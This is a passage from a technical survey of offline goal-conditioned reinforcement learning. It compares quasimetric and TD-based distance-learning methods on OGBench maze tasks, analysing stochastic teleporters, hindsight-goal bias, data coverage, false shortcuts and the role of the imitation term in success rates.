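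More data do not close the gap, since the theorem already assumes that the data contain every possible transition. With a lookup table, more data can even widen it, because a newly recorded lucky transition adds an arrow to the transition graph, which may shorten some distances and can't lengthen any.

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the error with a teleporter. The agent has one action, which sends it to state A or state B with equal probability (these are not the A and B of the street network). From A the goal is one step away, and from B it is ten steps away along a corridor. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

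| | Value | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive update | 0.99² = 0.980 | 2 |
| Optimal | ½ · 0.99² + ½ · 0.99¹¹ = 0.938 | 6.4 |

The plain average is 6.5 steps. Transitive RL, the version for neural networks, uses expectile regression instead of a maximum, so it is less extreme than the ideal update. If both landing places supply equally many training targets, its usual setting of κ = 0.7 gives 4.6 steps. That is still too short, because the regression favours short trips whether they result from luck or a good route.

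Several of the newest methods do not address this issue. Jeon and Lee define their problem as deterministic. Yamada and colleagues also assume deterministic transitions, and their main results cover medium, large and giant mazes but no mazes with teleporters.

### Grounding the update in one real step

Grounded Transitive RL keeps the product of two values and adds a TD target for single steps:

Q(s, a, g) ← γ Q(s′, a′, g),

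where a′ is the action recorded at s′. Averaged over many transitions, this target accounts for all the places where the action might lead. For goals drawn from the whole dataset, the method fits this target with symmetric regression, so that good and bad luck count equally. For goals that lie ahead on the same trajectory, it uses whichever is larger, the TD target or the product, and keeps κ = 0.7.

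Drawing goals from the whole dataset matters because picking them in hindsight, as these methods usually do, introduces a bias. Hindsight goals are states that the agent reached later, after chance had decided the outcome. In the teleporter example, state A becomes a goal only on trajectories where the teleporter sent the agent to A, so the action always succeeds in the training examples. The true value is half of 0.99, which at this discount factor puts A 70 steps away. A goal drawn from the whole dataset doesn't depend on where the agent landed, so the learner will sometimes pair the goal A with a jump to B. The target is then zero because no path leads from B to A.

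The bias is milder when the agent can reach the goal from both landing places. Hindsight sampling favours states that come soon afterwards, so trips through A supply the final goal in 52.3% of the relevant examples and trips through B in 47.7%, although the odds were even. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by giving each hindsight example the weight

h = Q(s, a, g) / (γ V(s′, g)).

The numerator is the value before the outcome is known, and the denominator is the discounted value afterward. In the example, a landing at A gets a weight of 0.957 and a landing at B gets 1.047, which restores the even split. An earlier method, USHER, corrects the same bias by training a separate model of future goals, while Grounded Transitive RL takes the numerator and denominator from the values it is already learning. Any errors in those values therefore carry over to the weights, which the method limits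 to between ½ and 2.

Reweighting can't add missing examples. When A is the goal, no hindsight example contains a jump to B, so only goals drawn at random from the whole dataset can lower the estimated chance of reaching A. In a large dataset, those draws rarely pick A, while hindsight regularly picks it after a jump to A, so a lookup table could still overestimate that chance.

Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem allows the learned distance to be too short when outcomes are random. It places the limit of their method between the value of the behaviour policy and the best-case value, a range that also contains the optimal value. In the teleporter example, the agent has only one action, so the behaviour policy is optimal. The theorem then permits any distance from the best-case 2 steps to the correct 6.4.

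The experiments suggest that much of the benefit has little to do with chance. Leaving out goals drawn from the whole dataset lowered performance by up to 60.6 percentage points on deterministic tasks, but by at most 20.1 on tasks with random outcomes. Using κ = 0.7 for the TD targets as well lowered performance by 9.0 and 8.6 points on two random tasks, and by 40.2 and 25.3 on two deterministic ones. A preference for high targets can evidently do harm even when outcomes are not random.

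### Results in the teleport mazes

OGBench's teleport maze has random black holes but is as big as its large maze, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what randomness does to each method. These are the success rates, in percent, that Park and colleagues report, first for the large maze and then for the teleport maze:

| Agent and data | Quasimetric RL | GCIVL | Contrastive learning | Imitation |
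|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 86 → 4 | 45 → 45 | 39 → 24 | 29 → 25 |
| Point, stitch | 84 → 9 | 12 → 44 | 0 → 4 | 7 → 31 |
| Ant, navigate | 75 → 35 | 16 → 39 | 83 → 53 | 24 → 26 |
| Ant, stitch | 18 → 24 | 18 → 39 | 11 → 31 | 3 → 31 |
| Ant, explore | 0 → 2 | 10 → 32 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 2 |

In the point mazes, Quasimetric RL is the best of these methods without teleports, but on the teleport tasks it is the worst with navigate data and the second worst with stitch data. GCIVL, a TD-style method with an ordinary network, does as well or better on the teleport tasks, so they aren't simply harder. Quasimetric RL's drop is the clearest experimental sign of the best-case error, but it is indirect because nobody measured the learned distances. The error may also not fully explain the drop. Only one of the three exits from the black holes is a dead end, so a success rate of 4% seems low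 even for an agent that risks entering them.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 add newer methods on the stitch data for the point maze with teleporters:

| Method | Myers and colleagues (2025) | Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | 8.6 | 12 |
| Contrastive learning | 4.1 | 0 |
| Contrastive Metric Distillation | 15.7 | – |
| Temporal Metric Distillation | 29.3 | – |
| Imitation | 31.5 | 31 |
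| Transitive RL | – | 40 |
| GCIVL | 44.4 | 43 |
| Grounded Transitive RL | – | 47 |

Myers and colleagues took most of their comparison figures from OGBench, and those in the table match OGBench's after rounding. They seem to have miscopied a figure in another row of their results, which lists GCIVL at 12.3% on the medium ant maze with navigate data, where OGBench reports 72%. Chowdhury and colleagues used a version of the tasks with simplified goals, which may explain the small differences between the columns.

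Myers and colleagues emphasise that Temporal Metric Distillation scores more than three times as high as Quasimetric RL and contrastive learning here. That fits the theory, but imitation and GCIVL both score higher. Temporal Metric Distillation does better in their other two teleport tests. On the explore data for the ant maze, it scored 49.6%, compared with 32.0% for GCIVL and 2.3% for Quasimetric RL. With camera images and stitch data, it scored 38.5%, while GCIVL and Quasimetric RL both scored 1.4%.

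Across the four teleport tasks in the 2026 comparison, Grounded Transitive RL averaged 42.2%, GCIVL 38.0%, Transitive RL 32.5% and Quasimetric RL 14.2%, the lowest of ten methods. On the ant maze with navigate data, contrastive learning scored 50%, one point more than Grounded Transitive RL.

The theory does not easily explain GCIVL's good results, because GCIVL's distances are biased too. It applies expectile regression to state values without conditioning on the action, so it partly credits lucky outcomes to good choices of action. In the street network with chance at B, a lookup table trained this way with κ = 0.7 and γ = 0.99 would put G 3.6 steps from A, between the best-case 3 and the correct 4. GCIQL, a related method that does condition on the action, scored only 25% in OGBench, compared with 44% for GCIVL.

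Performance also depends on how an agent uses its values. HIQL, another of OGBench's methods, uses a GCIVL value function to choose subgoals. *NFTR* warns that choosing subgoals by value alone can be too optimistic when outcomes are random, since the best-looking subgoal may be an exit that the agent can't choose. With navigate data for the point mazes, HIQL scored 58% in the large maze and 18% in the teleport maze, while GCIVL scored 45% in both.

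Even exact discounted distances would not guarantee a high score on OGBench, which counts only whether the agent reaches the goal in time. Suppose two of a teleporter's three exits lead to the goal and the third never does. The one-in-three risk of failure adds 40 steps to the discounted distance through the teleporter at γ = 0.99, the value Chowdhury and colleagues used in all their teleport tasks, and 81 steps at the 0.995 used for Temporal Metric Distillation. If the safe route is longer than the jump by more than that, an agent with perfect distances will jump and fail a third of the time. It would score lower than an agent that always walks the safe route and arrives in time.

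## What happens where the data are missing

The behaviour policy determines which transitions appear in the recordings (the support of the data) and how often each one appears. A method that looks for shortest paths can ignore the frequencies, but it still depends on the support.

In the street network, the recorded trips were A → B → D → E → C → G and F → B → C → G. Suppose only the number of copies of each trip changes:

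| Copies of trip one and trip two | A to G, pooled policy | A to G, Quasimetric RL with exact constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 and 1 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 999 and 1 | 4.998 | 3 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 5 |

The behaviour distance rises gradually as trip two becomes rarer. The recovered distance stays at 3 as long as the data contain at least one copy of trip two. It jumps to 5 when the last copy is removed, because no other trip uses the street from B to C.

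The 5 is the length of the shortest route along recorded streets. Trip one would look the same whether the street from B to C was closed or this driver simply never took it, so a learner that uses only this data must return the same distance in both cases. The correct distance is 5 if the street was closed and 3 if it was open, so the learner's answer must be wrong by at least one step in one of these cases. No network or loss can avoid this error without an assumption about unrecorded streets.

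A finite dataset can also lack rare actions by chance. If a policy takes an action 1% of the time in some state, there is a 37% chance that the action never appears in 100 visits to that state, and a 0.7% chance that it never appears in 500. A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its recordings usually contain only one action per state.

### What each theorem assumes about coverage

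The guarantees from the earlier sections all assume that nothing important is missing:

| Method | Required coverage | What the theorem then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | Every transition the environment allows, and sampled starts and goals that cover the pairs of interest | The optimal distance, if outcomes are not random |
| Transitive update | Every possible transition, in a lookup table | The best-case distance |
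| Temporal Metric Distillation | A behaviour policy that might take any action in any state, and an exact estimate of its distances | The optimal distance, even with random outcomes |
| Multistep Quasimetric Estimation | A behaviour policy that might take any action in any state | A policy at least as good as the behaviour policy |

Myers and colleagues describe Temporal Metric Distillation as the first method that can use quasimetric structure "to learn optimal policies from offline data, even in stochastic settings". Their theorem supports this claim only when the data have full coverage.

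For a single journey, these conditions are stronger than necessary. When nothing is random, Quasimetric RL with exact constraints returns the optimal distance if the data contain every step of one shortest route, even if the steps come from different trips. From A to G, those steps are A → B, B → C and C → G. When outcomes are random, the distance depends on the odds of each outcome, so one recording of each step is not enough.

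### Distances that are too long or too short

The Quasimetric RL objective pushes states as far apart as the recorded transitions allow, so missing transitions make distances too long. In a continuous space, a lookup table would make this error almost everywhere. Two trips across a room that stay a centimetre apart share no state, so the table would contain no route from one trip to the other.

A neural network can connect the two trips because it tends to give similar vectors to similar states. But two points on opposite sides of a thin wall also have similar coordinates. If the network gives them similar vectors too, it creates a false shortcut through the wall.

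The triangle inequality then spreads this error to other journeys. Suppose it takes 40 steps to walk around a wall from x to y, but the network puts them 2 steps apart. If s is 5 steps from x and g is 5 steps from y, then

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, x) + d(x, y) + d(y, g) = 5 + 2 + 5 = 12,

although the real journey takes at least 30 steps if the agent can walk equally fast in both directions. The spreading objective works against false shortcuts, because it pushes x and y apart as far as the network can separate them. How well this works depends on how sharply the network's output can change between one side of the wall and the other.

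An agent that can still explore can check its learned distances. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the learned distance between two states is small but the agent has never observed a short path between them, it should test whether they are really close. An offline agent can't do this, so it may take an unnecessary detour if its distances are too long, or keep walking into a wall if they are too short.

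### Actions that nobody took

Temporal Metric Distillation also applies action invariance to actions that nobody took in a given state. The condition is still correct for these actions, even for driving into a wall, but the recordings don't show where they lead.

What this does to the learned distance is an inference from the losses, not a measured result. Suppose trip two is missing, but drivers made similar turns at other junctions, so the network can represent a turn from B towards C. Action invariance and the triangle inequality require

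d(B, G) ≤ d((B, towards C), G).

The one-step and contrastive losses never directly train the right-hand distance, because both start from recorded state-action pairs. That distance therefore depends on how the network generalises from other junctions. If the network estimates it as 2, the distance from B to G can be at most 2, and the distance from A to G at most 3. These limits are correct if the street is open, but if it is closed, they imply a shortcut that doesn't exist.

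The contrastive loss gives some protection against false shortcuts because it keeps the distance from A's recorded action to G near the behaviour distance of 5. Through the triangle inequality, this also partly constrains the distances from B. But the loss penalises a correct shortcut just as much as a false one.

Zheng and colleagues compare action invariance to the value loss in expectile methods, which pushes the learned value toward that of the best action in the data when the expectile is close to 1. The comparison holds only for recorded actions. Expectile regression leaves other actions out, while action invariance lets the network's estimates for them lower the learned distance.

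### The oracle limited to recorded transitions

The MountainCar test shows how well a network can generalise beyond its data. Wang and colleagues scored the learned agents against an oracle agent that has access to the full dynamics and whose performance defines a score of 100. They also tested a second oracle that uses only transitions from the dataset.

| Agent | Top of the hill | Nine goals |
|---|---|---|
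| Oracle with dataset transitions | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| Quasimetric RL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Quasimetric RL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | 83.9 | 72.3 |

The paper's appendix doesn't define the second oracle. The closest description is a figure caption about true distances "based on transitions appearing in dataset". This suggests that the oracle is an agent that follows the shortest paths in the graph of recorded transitions. It is unclear what this agent does when it starts from a state with no recorded route to the goal. Its behavior in those cases could affect its score considerably.

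Such starts are probably common, because the test begins from every state. The random driver's 199,888 transitions average only 2.6 for each of the 76,800 combinations of state and action. Even if the transitions had been spread uniformly at random, about 7% of the combinations would have none. The real share is probably much higher, because a random driver rarely gets far up the hill.

If this reading is right, the second oracle has the distances that Quasimetric RL's theorem would give with constraints on only the recorded transitions. Quasimetric RL outscored this oracle by 27 points on the hilltop and 10 on the nine goals, so it must have generalised correctly to many states or actions that the data lacked. This is relatively easy in MountainCar, where cars with similar positions and speeds respond similarly to the same action. The agent also has a second network that predicts where each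 action leads, and the test doesn't show how much each network contributed.

Quasimetrics explain little of the advantage on the hilltop goal, since ordinary Q-learning trained for that goal alone scored 98.7. On the nine goals, only Quasimetric RL and Q-learning with a quasimetric network beat the oracle. The quasimetric structure may therefore help methods generalise across goals, at least when the learning rule also targets the optimal distance.

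### Assuming equal speed in every direction

In MountainCar, the network's smoothness happened to suit the environment. Other methods make explicit assumptions about what lies between the recorded transitions. Giammarino and Qureshi's Eikonal-constrained Quasimetric RL assumes the agent can move equally fast in every direction.

Suppose each unit of time costs 1. If the agent moves with velocity v, its distance to the goal changes at the rate ∇d · v, where ∇d is the slope of the distance with respect to the agent's state. On the best route, the distance falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. An agent that can move at speed 1 in any direction gets the fastest fall by moving straight down the slope, so

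‖∇d(s, g)‖ = 1.

This is the Eikonal equation, which also describes a wavefront spreading at constant speed. The method keeps the spreading objective of Quasimetric RL but replaces the limits on recorded transitions with a penalty on (‖∇d‖ − 1)², so training needs only sampled states and goals. If a map of the free space is available, the states can even come from places that nobody visited.

Assuming that an agent can move equally fast in every direction gives up much of what makes quasimetrics useful. Such an agent can retrace any route at the same speed, so the true distance is symmetric, which rules out the car on the hill. Giammarino and Qureshi's recovery theorem also assumes a convex region without obstacles, where the agent can travel in a straight line between any two states, so it does not apply to a maze as a whole.

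The walls of a maze affect training only indirectly. The penalty applies at sampled states, and no samples lie inside a wall, so the distance can rise steeply there. Unless samples also come from a map, an open corridor that nobody visited has none either, so the method cannot distinguish it from a wall.

Giammarino and Qureshi tested the slope constraint by comparing it with the usual limits on recorded steps, using the same hierarchical agent, which picks subgoals and then moves towards them. These are the success rates, in percent:

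| Maze and data | Distance defined on | Limits on recorded steps | Slope constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, navigate | position | 69 | 82 |
| Point, giant, stitch | position | 54 | 73 |
| Point, large, stitch | position | 91 | 78 |
| Ant, large, navigate | full state | 85 | 74 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | full state | 23 | 8 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | position | 67 | 66 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | position | 52 | 61 |
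| Humanoid, large, stitch | position | 67 | 63 |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | position | 40 | 69 |

The last four rows come from a separate experiment with longer training, in which a second value function controls the robot's movements, so results can be compared only within a row. The slope constraint helps most in giant mazes when the distance depends only on position. It hurts in the ant mazes when the distance also covers joint angles and velocities, where assuming equal speed in every direction makes little sense. Giammarino and Qureshi describe the two versions as on par there, but the slope constraint did worse by 2 to 13 points in the four medium and large ant mazes.

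They also measured how often the agent touches a wall. In the giant point maze with navigate data, the original Quasimetric RL agent spent 60% of its time touching walls, compared with 18% under the slope constraint. They attribute the lower rates to more accurate values. However, the hierarchical agent without the constraint spent only 20% of its time touching walls, so most of the improvement came from how the agent chose its actions.

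In another experiment, Giammarino and Qureshi trained on 100,000 random hand positions of a robot arm, without any transitions. The arm moved its hand down the slope of the learned distance and reached about 40% of its goals. This shows that something useful can be learned from positions alone, but the success rate is low for a task that fits the assumptions well. They used settings from their other tasks without tuning them and present the result as a proof of concept.

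### Estimating possible motions and walls

Yamada and colleagues developed ReQRL, which estimates from the data how the agent can move. Their motivating example is a car that can't drive sideways. It can still shift sideways by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. A constraint that looks only at instantaneous motion misses this, so ReQRL considers everything the agent can do in k steps. If R(s) is the set of displacements it can achieve from s in that time, the constraint is

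max over δ in R(s) of [−∇d(s, g) · δ] = 1,

with distances now measured in units of k steps. The best available motion must bring the goal closer by exactly one unit. The value of k is 1 for the point, 12 for the ant and 48 for the humanoid.

To estimate R(s), Yamada and colleagues fit a linear model to the recorded transitions:

r′ = A r + B a + b + error,

where r contains the position and a few other quantities, such as velocity and heading. Applying the model k times gives the estimated displacements. Because B is the same everywhere, the model also predicts the effect of actions that nobody took in a particular state. In reality, the effect of driving forward depends on the car's heading. The sideways manoeuvre relies on this interaction, which the model can represent only as part of its error term.

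ReQRL handles walls separately by marking the grid cells that contain recorded positions, filling small holes and treating the edge of the marked area as a wall. A penalty then discourages the estimated distance to the goal from decreasing outward across that edge. This addresses false shortcuts directly, but it also treats unvisited corridors as walls. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on data coverage.

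Their theorem assumes the true set of possible motions, walls included. It bounds the error by

|d(s, g) − d*(s, g)| ≤ (ε + Lρ²/2τ) · d*(s, g) + β.

Here ε is how far the constraint is from holding exactly, L limits how quickly the slope changes, ρ is the longest displacement within the time horizon τ, and β is the error close to the goal. If the bracket equals 0.1, a distance of 1,000 steps can be wrong by up to 100 steps plus β. The bound doesn't cover errors in the estimated motions or walls.

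The explore data for the ant mazes are a good test of the difference between frequency and support, because their aimless trips cover the maze well. ReQRL succeeded 97% of the time in the medium maze and 83% in the large one. The hierarchical version of Eikonal-constrained Quasimetric RL scored 45% and 9%. The original Quasimetric RL scored 1% and 0%, so good coverage was not enough for it. GAS, a planner that builds a graph from learned travel times, scored 96% and 92%, which shows that a quasimetric isn't necessary for high success rates.

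ReQRL also did well in the same mazes when Yamada and colleagues tested it with a car that must turn before it can change direction. In the giant maze with navigate data, ReQRL succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GAS and 13% for the hierarchical Eikonal method. They suggest that the gain comes from considering motions over several steps. But they don't report tests that remove the multi-step motions or the wall penalty, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also chose the weights of the two penalties separately for different robots, datasets and maze sizes.

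### Keeping plans close to the data

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* learns a distance with the objective of Quasimetric RL but relies on it only over short ranges. The agent plans longer journeys through a set of landmarks, using the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to find the shortest route between them. The planner ignores any direct connection longer than a cut-off, because long learned distances may be inaccurate.

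The method places the landmarks by treating them as particles that repel each other, with a force that weakens as the learned distance between them grows. This spreads them through the maze. A classifier keeps them from drifting out of the maze by estimating whether a state belongs to the area covered by the data.

The recordings contain only reachable states, so the method must generate unreachable ones to train the classifier. It picks random points on the line through two recorded states, either between them or beyond one of them. Some of these points lie in open corridors and are wrongly labeled unreachable, so training gives the recorded states extra weight to compensate.

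The theorem about the classifier assumes that every reachable state is within a small distance ε of a recorded state. Under this assumption, the classifier gives high scores to all reachable states and low scores to generated points at least η away from the data. The theorem doesn't cover unreachable points closer than η to the data, which can include points inside a thin wall.

When the researchers removed the classifier's influence on the landmarks in the giant point maze, many landmarks moved outside the maze. The planner could then route the agent through these "phantom" regions, using estimated travel times that were too short. This is the clearest example of the false-shortcut error. The paper shows it in a picture but doesn't report how much success fell.

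With the classifier, the method reached 99% of its goals in the giant point maze with stitch data, compared with 50% for Quasimetric RL. The tests cover only point mazes, where a state is just a position and a point between two states is easy to interpret. Even among these, the mazes with teleporters caused problems because the landmarks no longer spread evenly.

The classifier can't recover a path that is missing from the data. If the only direct way from B to C were a long corridor that nobody had entered, the classifier would treat the corridor as unreachable, and the planned route from A to G would still go through D and E.

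## Whether distances closer to optimal produce better goal-reaching

Success rates on OGBench only partly support the expectation that methods with distances closer to optimal reach more goals. Quasimetric RL and Temporal Metric Distillation aim to learn the optimal distance, Transitive RL aims for the best route it can assemble from recorded trajectories, and MQE's distances include some of the behaviour policy's detours. For comparison, contrastive learning estimates the behaviour distance directly, and HIQL is hierarchical, with one policy that picks a nearby subgoal and another that moves towards it.

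### Navigate and stitch scores

These are success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

| Maze and data | Quasimetric RL | Temporal Metric Distillation | MQE | Contrastive | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium, stitch | 80 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 74 |
| Point, giant, navigate | 69 | 40 | 73 | 27 | 46 |
| Point, giant, stitch | 50 | 9 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant, medium, navigate | 88 | 94 | – | 95 | 96 |
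| Ant, large, navigate | 75 | 82 | – | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 3 | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanoid, medium, navigate | 21 | 65 | – | 60 | 89 |
| Humanoid, medium, stitch | 18 | 69 | – | 36 | 88 |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 | 3 |

The giant-maze rows come from Zheng and colleagues, and the medium point maze from *NFTR*. The other rows come from Myers and colleagues, who took their baselines from OGBench and did not test HIQL. The HIQL scores in those rows come from *NFTR* and *MSPR* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2026).

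Quasimetric RL does best in the point mazes. In the medium maze with stitch data, it scored 80% in Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues' comparison, higher than any other non-hierarchical method they tested. The lead is small, since GCIVL scored 75% and Quasimetric RL's own scores had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. The small effect of data type on its score is more telling. In OGBench, it scored 82% with navigate data and 80% with stitch data in the medium maze, and 86% and 84% in the large one. A method that uses only single transitions should show this small effect. However, its score in the large maze varied widely with the data in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, so the pattern may depend on the set-up.

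The pattern disappears with legged agents. In the medium ant maze, Quasimetric RL falls from 88% with navigate data to 59% with stitch data, and in the large one from 75% to 18%. Contrastive learning falls from 95% to 53% and from 83% to 11% in the same mazes. With the humanoid and stitch data in the medium maze, Quasimetric RL scores 18%, half of contrastive learning's score. It scored 80% with the point in a medium maze, so the drop to 18% probably has more to do with controlling 21 joints than with finding the route.

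Contrastive learning beats Quasimetric RL on all three navigate rows with legged agents and matches Temporal Metric Distillation in the ant mazes. A likely reason for the navigate results is that the expert that collected the data makes fairly direct trips, so the distances in the data are already fairly close to optimal.

Temporal Metric Distillation and Quasimetric RL both aim at the optimal distance, but they have opposite strengths and weaknesses. Temporal Metric Distillation does well with the humanoid and badly in point mazes with stitch data. Its near-zero score in the medium point maze, reported in *NFTR*, may be too low, because *NFTR* also gives it 0.9% on a teleport task with camera images where Myers and colleagues report 38.5%. But Zheng and colleagues, the four researchers who developed the method, report only 9% in the giant point maze, so poor tuning by a competitor can't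 explain that score.

MQE has the best score in every row where it was tested except the medium point maze, even though its theorem guarantees only that it matches the behaviour policy. Zheng and colleagues also built a "colossal" ant maze, 1.5 times as large as the giant one in each dimension. There, MQE reached 49% of the goals with navigate data and 28% with stitch data. Temporal Metric Distillation reached 22% and 0%, and Quasimetric RL failed on both.

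None of these papers tested Transitive RL. Chowdhury and colleagues found that it did worse than contrastive learning in the large ant maze and worse than Quasimetric RL on stitch tasks.

Some published baseline scores look wrong. Myers and colleagues list the same GCIVL and GCIQL scores for the medium ant maze with navigate data as for the medium humanoid maze with stitch data, apparently because of a copying error in the ant maze row. The error makes Temporal Metric Distillation look 81 points better than these two TD methods in the ant maze, when the real gap is about 22. In Zheng and colleagues' results, each of three baselines has the same score on three quite different tasks. One of these tasks uses two cubes, and contrastive learning's score on it is listed as 1.5% instead of the published 10%.

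### Changing the target and little else

Comparing Contrastive Metric Distillation with Temporal Metric Distillation is fairer, because both start from contrastive learning and use a quasimetric network. Only Temporal Metric Distillation adds the conditions that should move the behaviour distance towards the optimal distance.

Myers and colleagues tested both methods on nine maze tasks without teleporters or camera images. On the four with navigate data, the extra conditions raised the success rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points, though they lowered it by 2.6 in the large ant maze. On the five with stitch data, the average gain was 6.5 points, and the largest was in the large humanoid maze, where success rose from 9.3% to 23.0%. We would expect this pattern if getting closer to the optimal distance helps mainly when the recorded trips are a poor guide to the whole journey.

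It is still weak evidence about distances, because the two methods differ in their critic networks as well as in the added conditions. The gains also don't hold everywhere. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Contrastive Metric Distillation did better in the giant point maze with navigate data, by 45% to 40%, and in the giant ant maze with camera images and stitch data, by 22% to 15%.

### Changing the policy and little else

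HIQL uses a GCIVL value function, so the two methods should be about equally close to the optimal distance. They differ in how they turn values into actions, because GCIVL has only one policy, which heads straight for the goal. Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues list both at their standard settings on navigate data:

| Maze | GCIVL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 63 | 79 |
| Ant, large | 16 | 91 |
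| Ant, giant | 0 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium | 24 | 89 |

A gain of 75 points in the large ant maze is far larger than any gain from changing the target. One reason a hierarchy might help is that a single step changes the distance to a far goal very little, while reaching a subgoal many steps ahead changes it enough to stand out from errors in the estimated distance.

Information about the behaviour policy can also help a network learn useful features. The method in *MSPR* trains an encoder to predict several things from the recordings, including the discounted return of the recorded trip, which is a sample of the behaviour policy's value. A TD critic then learns from those features without altering them. When Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues removed the return prediction, success fell from 68% to 0% in the giant ant maze and from 67% to 0% in the medium humanoid maze.

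They also bound the error of the best possible critic on these features. It is at most the error from information the encoder has discarded, plus the gap between the behaviour policy's values and the optimal ones. Predicting returns reduces only the error from discarded information. The large gains in long mazes suggest that this error was the more serious problem there, and that a representation organised around the wrong distance can still be a good basis for learning a better one.

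### How the imitation term brings the behaviour policy back

For continuous actions, most of these methods train a policy network with two terms. Leaving out the weighting between different kinds of goals, Myers and colleagues minimise

d((s, π(s, g)), g) + α ‖π(s, g) − a‖²,

where a is the recorded action and g, in the imitation term, is a state reached later on the same trajectory. The first term prefers actions that leave the goal close. The second keeps the policy near actions in the data, where the learned distance is more trustworthy.

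The imitation term depends on how often each action appears, even if the distance does not. Take the junction B in the street network, and let the agent steer with a number from −1, the road to D, to 1, the road to C. Suppose the agent has the exact optimal distances to G, 4 steps via D and 2 via C, with a steady change in between, so that d = 3 − π. Setting the slope of the whole loss to zero gives

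π = (average recorded action) + 1/(2α),

cut off at 1. With one copy of each trip the average recorded action is 0, and with nine copies of trip one it is −0.8. The policy then steers as follows:

| Imitation weight α | One copy of each trip | Nine copies of trip one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −0.63 |

With α = 1, the number of copies of trip one in the data determines whether the agent leans towards C or D, even though its distances are perfect in both cases. Doubling every distance would make them badly wrong, but it would turn the agent with nine copies back towards C, at 0.2. Zheng and colleagues avoid this dependence on overall scale by normalising the distance term, but the agent is still pulled towards the average recorded action.

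Researchers choose α separately for different environments. For MQE in the ant mazes, it rises from 0.003 with explore data to 0.03 with stitch data and 0.1 with navigate data. For some manipulation tasks with camera images it is 3, a thousand times the smallest value. This pattern makes sense because imitation is more useful when the recorded actions are good. But this tuning adjusts the agent to the quality of the behaviour policy before the success rate is measured. A method could learn a poor distance and compensate by imitating more, or learn a good one and lose the benefit.

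Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues show a case of the first kind. Their agent moves a cube to its goal, but its learned values do not reflect that progress. They attribute this to the imitation term.

### Right actions from wrong distances

Even without imitation, an agent's choices depend only on how the distances rank its actions. Doubling the distances, squaring them or adding 50 steps to all of them doesn't change that ranking, even if a different change is used for each state and goal. So infinitely many wrong distance functions produce an agent that acts optimally.

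Conversely, a distance can be accurate on average and still be nearly useless for steering. Suppose a goal is 1,000 steps away down a corridor. A step forward leaves 999 steps and a step back leaves 1,001, so the two options differ by only 2 steps, or 0.2% of the distance to the goal. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%, the agent picks the wrong direction about 44% of the time. If both estimates are too high by the same 1%, it always picks the right one. The agent's choice depends on how errors differ between neighbouring states, which an average error over random pairs of states doesn't measure.

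Maps of learned distances don't establish whether distances closer to optimal improve goal-reaching either. Zheng and colleagues mapped the distances that methods trained on explore data learned in the large ant maze. They judged Temporal Metric Distillation's map the best among the baselines, with only minor flaws, while the maps for contrastive learning and Quasimetric RL contained many artefacts. Yet Temporal Metric Distillation almost never reached its goals there, like the other two. MQE's map had the structure they sought, and MQE was the only method that succeeded often. Yamada and colleagues also use coloured maps to show that ReQRL's distances account for walls, unlike straight-line distances, but these maps don't test whether the distances are the right size.

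### Using the inequality without the distance

*NFTR* takes the gap between distances and decisions further than the other papers. It keeps HIQL's two policies and its value function, and uses a quasimetric only to judge subgoals. For a state s, a subgoal w and a goal g, it computes the slack,

Δ = d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g),

which measures how much longer the journey becomes if it has to pass through w. In the street network with optimal distances, B has no slack on the way from A to G, since 1 + 2 = 3. D has a slack of 2 + 3 − 3 = 2.

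HIQL trains its subgoal policy to imitate recorded subgoals, giving more weight to those that raise the estimated value. *NFTR* multiplies each weight by exp(−κΔ), where Δ is the slack, so with κ = 1 a slack of 2 cuts the weight to 14% of its original value. A quasimetric network can't produce a negative slack, so this correction never increases a subgoal's weight, even if the learned distances are inaccurate.

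The paper tests how much accuracy matters by never training the distance network at all. These are averages over five tasks, four with teleporters and one with stitch data in the medium point maze:

| Subgoal policy | Distance network | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 35.8 |
| Normalizing flow | none | 55.1 |
| Normalizing flow | untrained | 55.5 |
| Normalizing flow | trained | 57.9 |

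Most of the improvement came from replacing a Gaussian policy with a normalizing flow to propose subgoals, without any change in the distances. A flow can propose several distinct subgoals, while a Gaussian policy proposes something near their average, which may lie inside a wall when there are two corridors to choose from. Training the distance network added 2.4 points on average over leaving it at its random starting values, and never more than 4 on a single task.

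An untrained network tends to give similar vectors to similar states, so its slack may still identify subgoals that are far out of the way on the map. On two of the five tasks, including the point maze where the full method scored 98%, the chosen setting was κ = 0, which switches the slack off, so it did not affect those results.

Another test in *NFTR* used the trained distance to reward subgoals that reduce the remaining distance to the goal. Across the four teleport tasks, adding this reward to the value function gave 44.0%, compared with 44.5% for the value function alone. Subtracting the slack instead gave 47.9%. The inequality was therefore more useful than the distance itself, at least where a teleporter can make a lucky jump look like progress.

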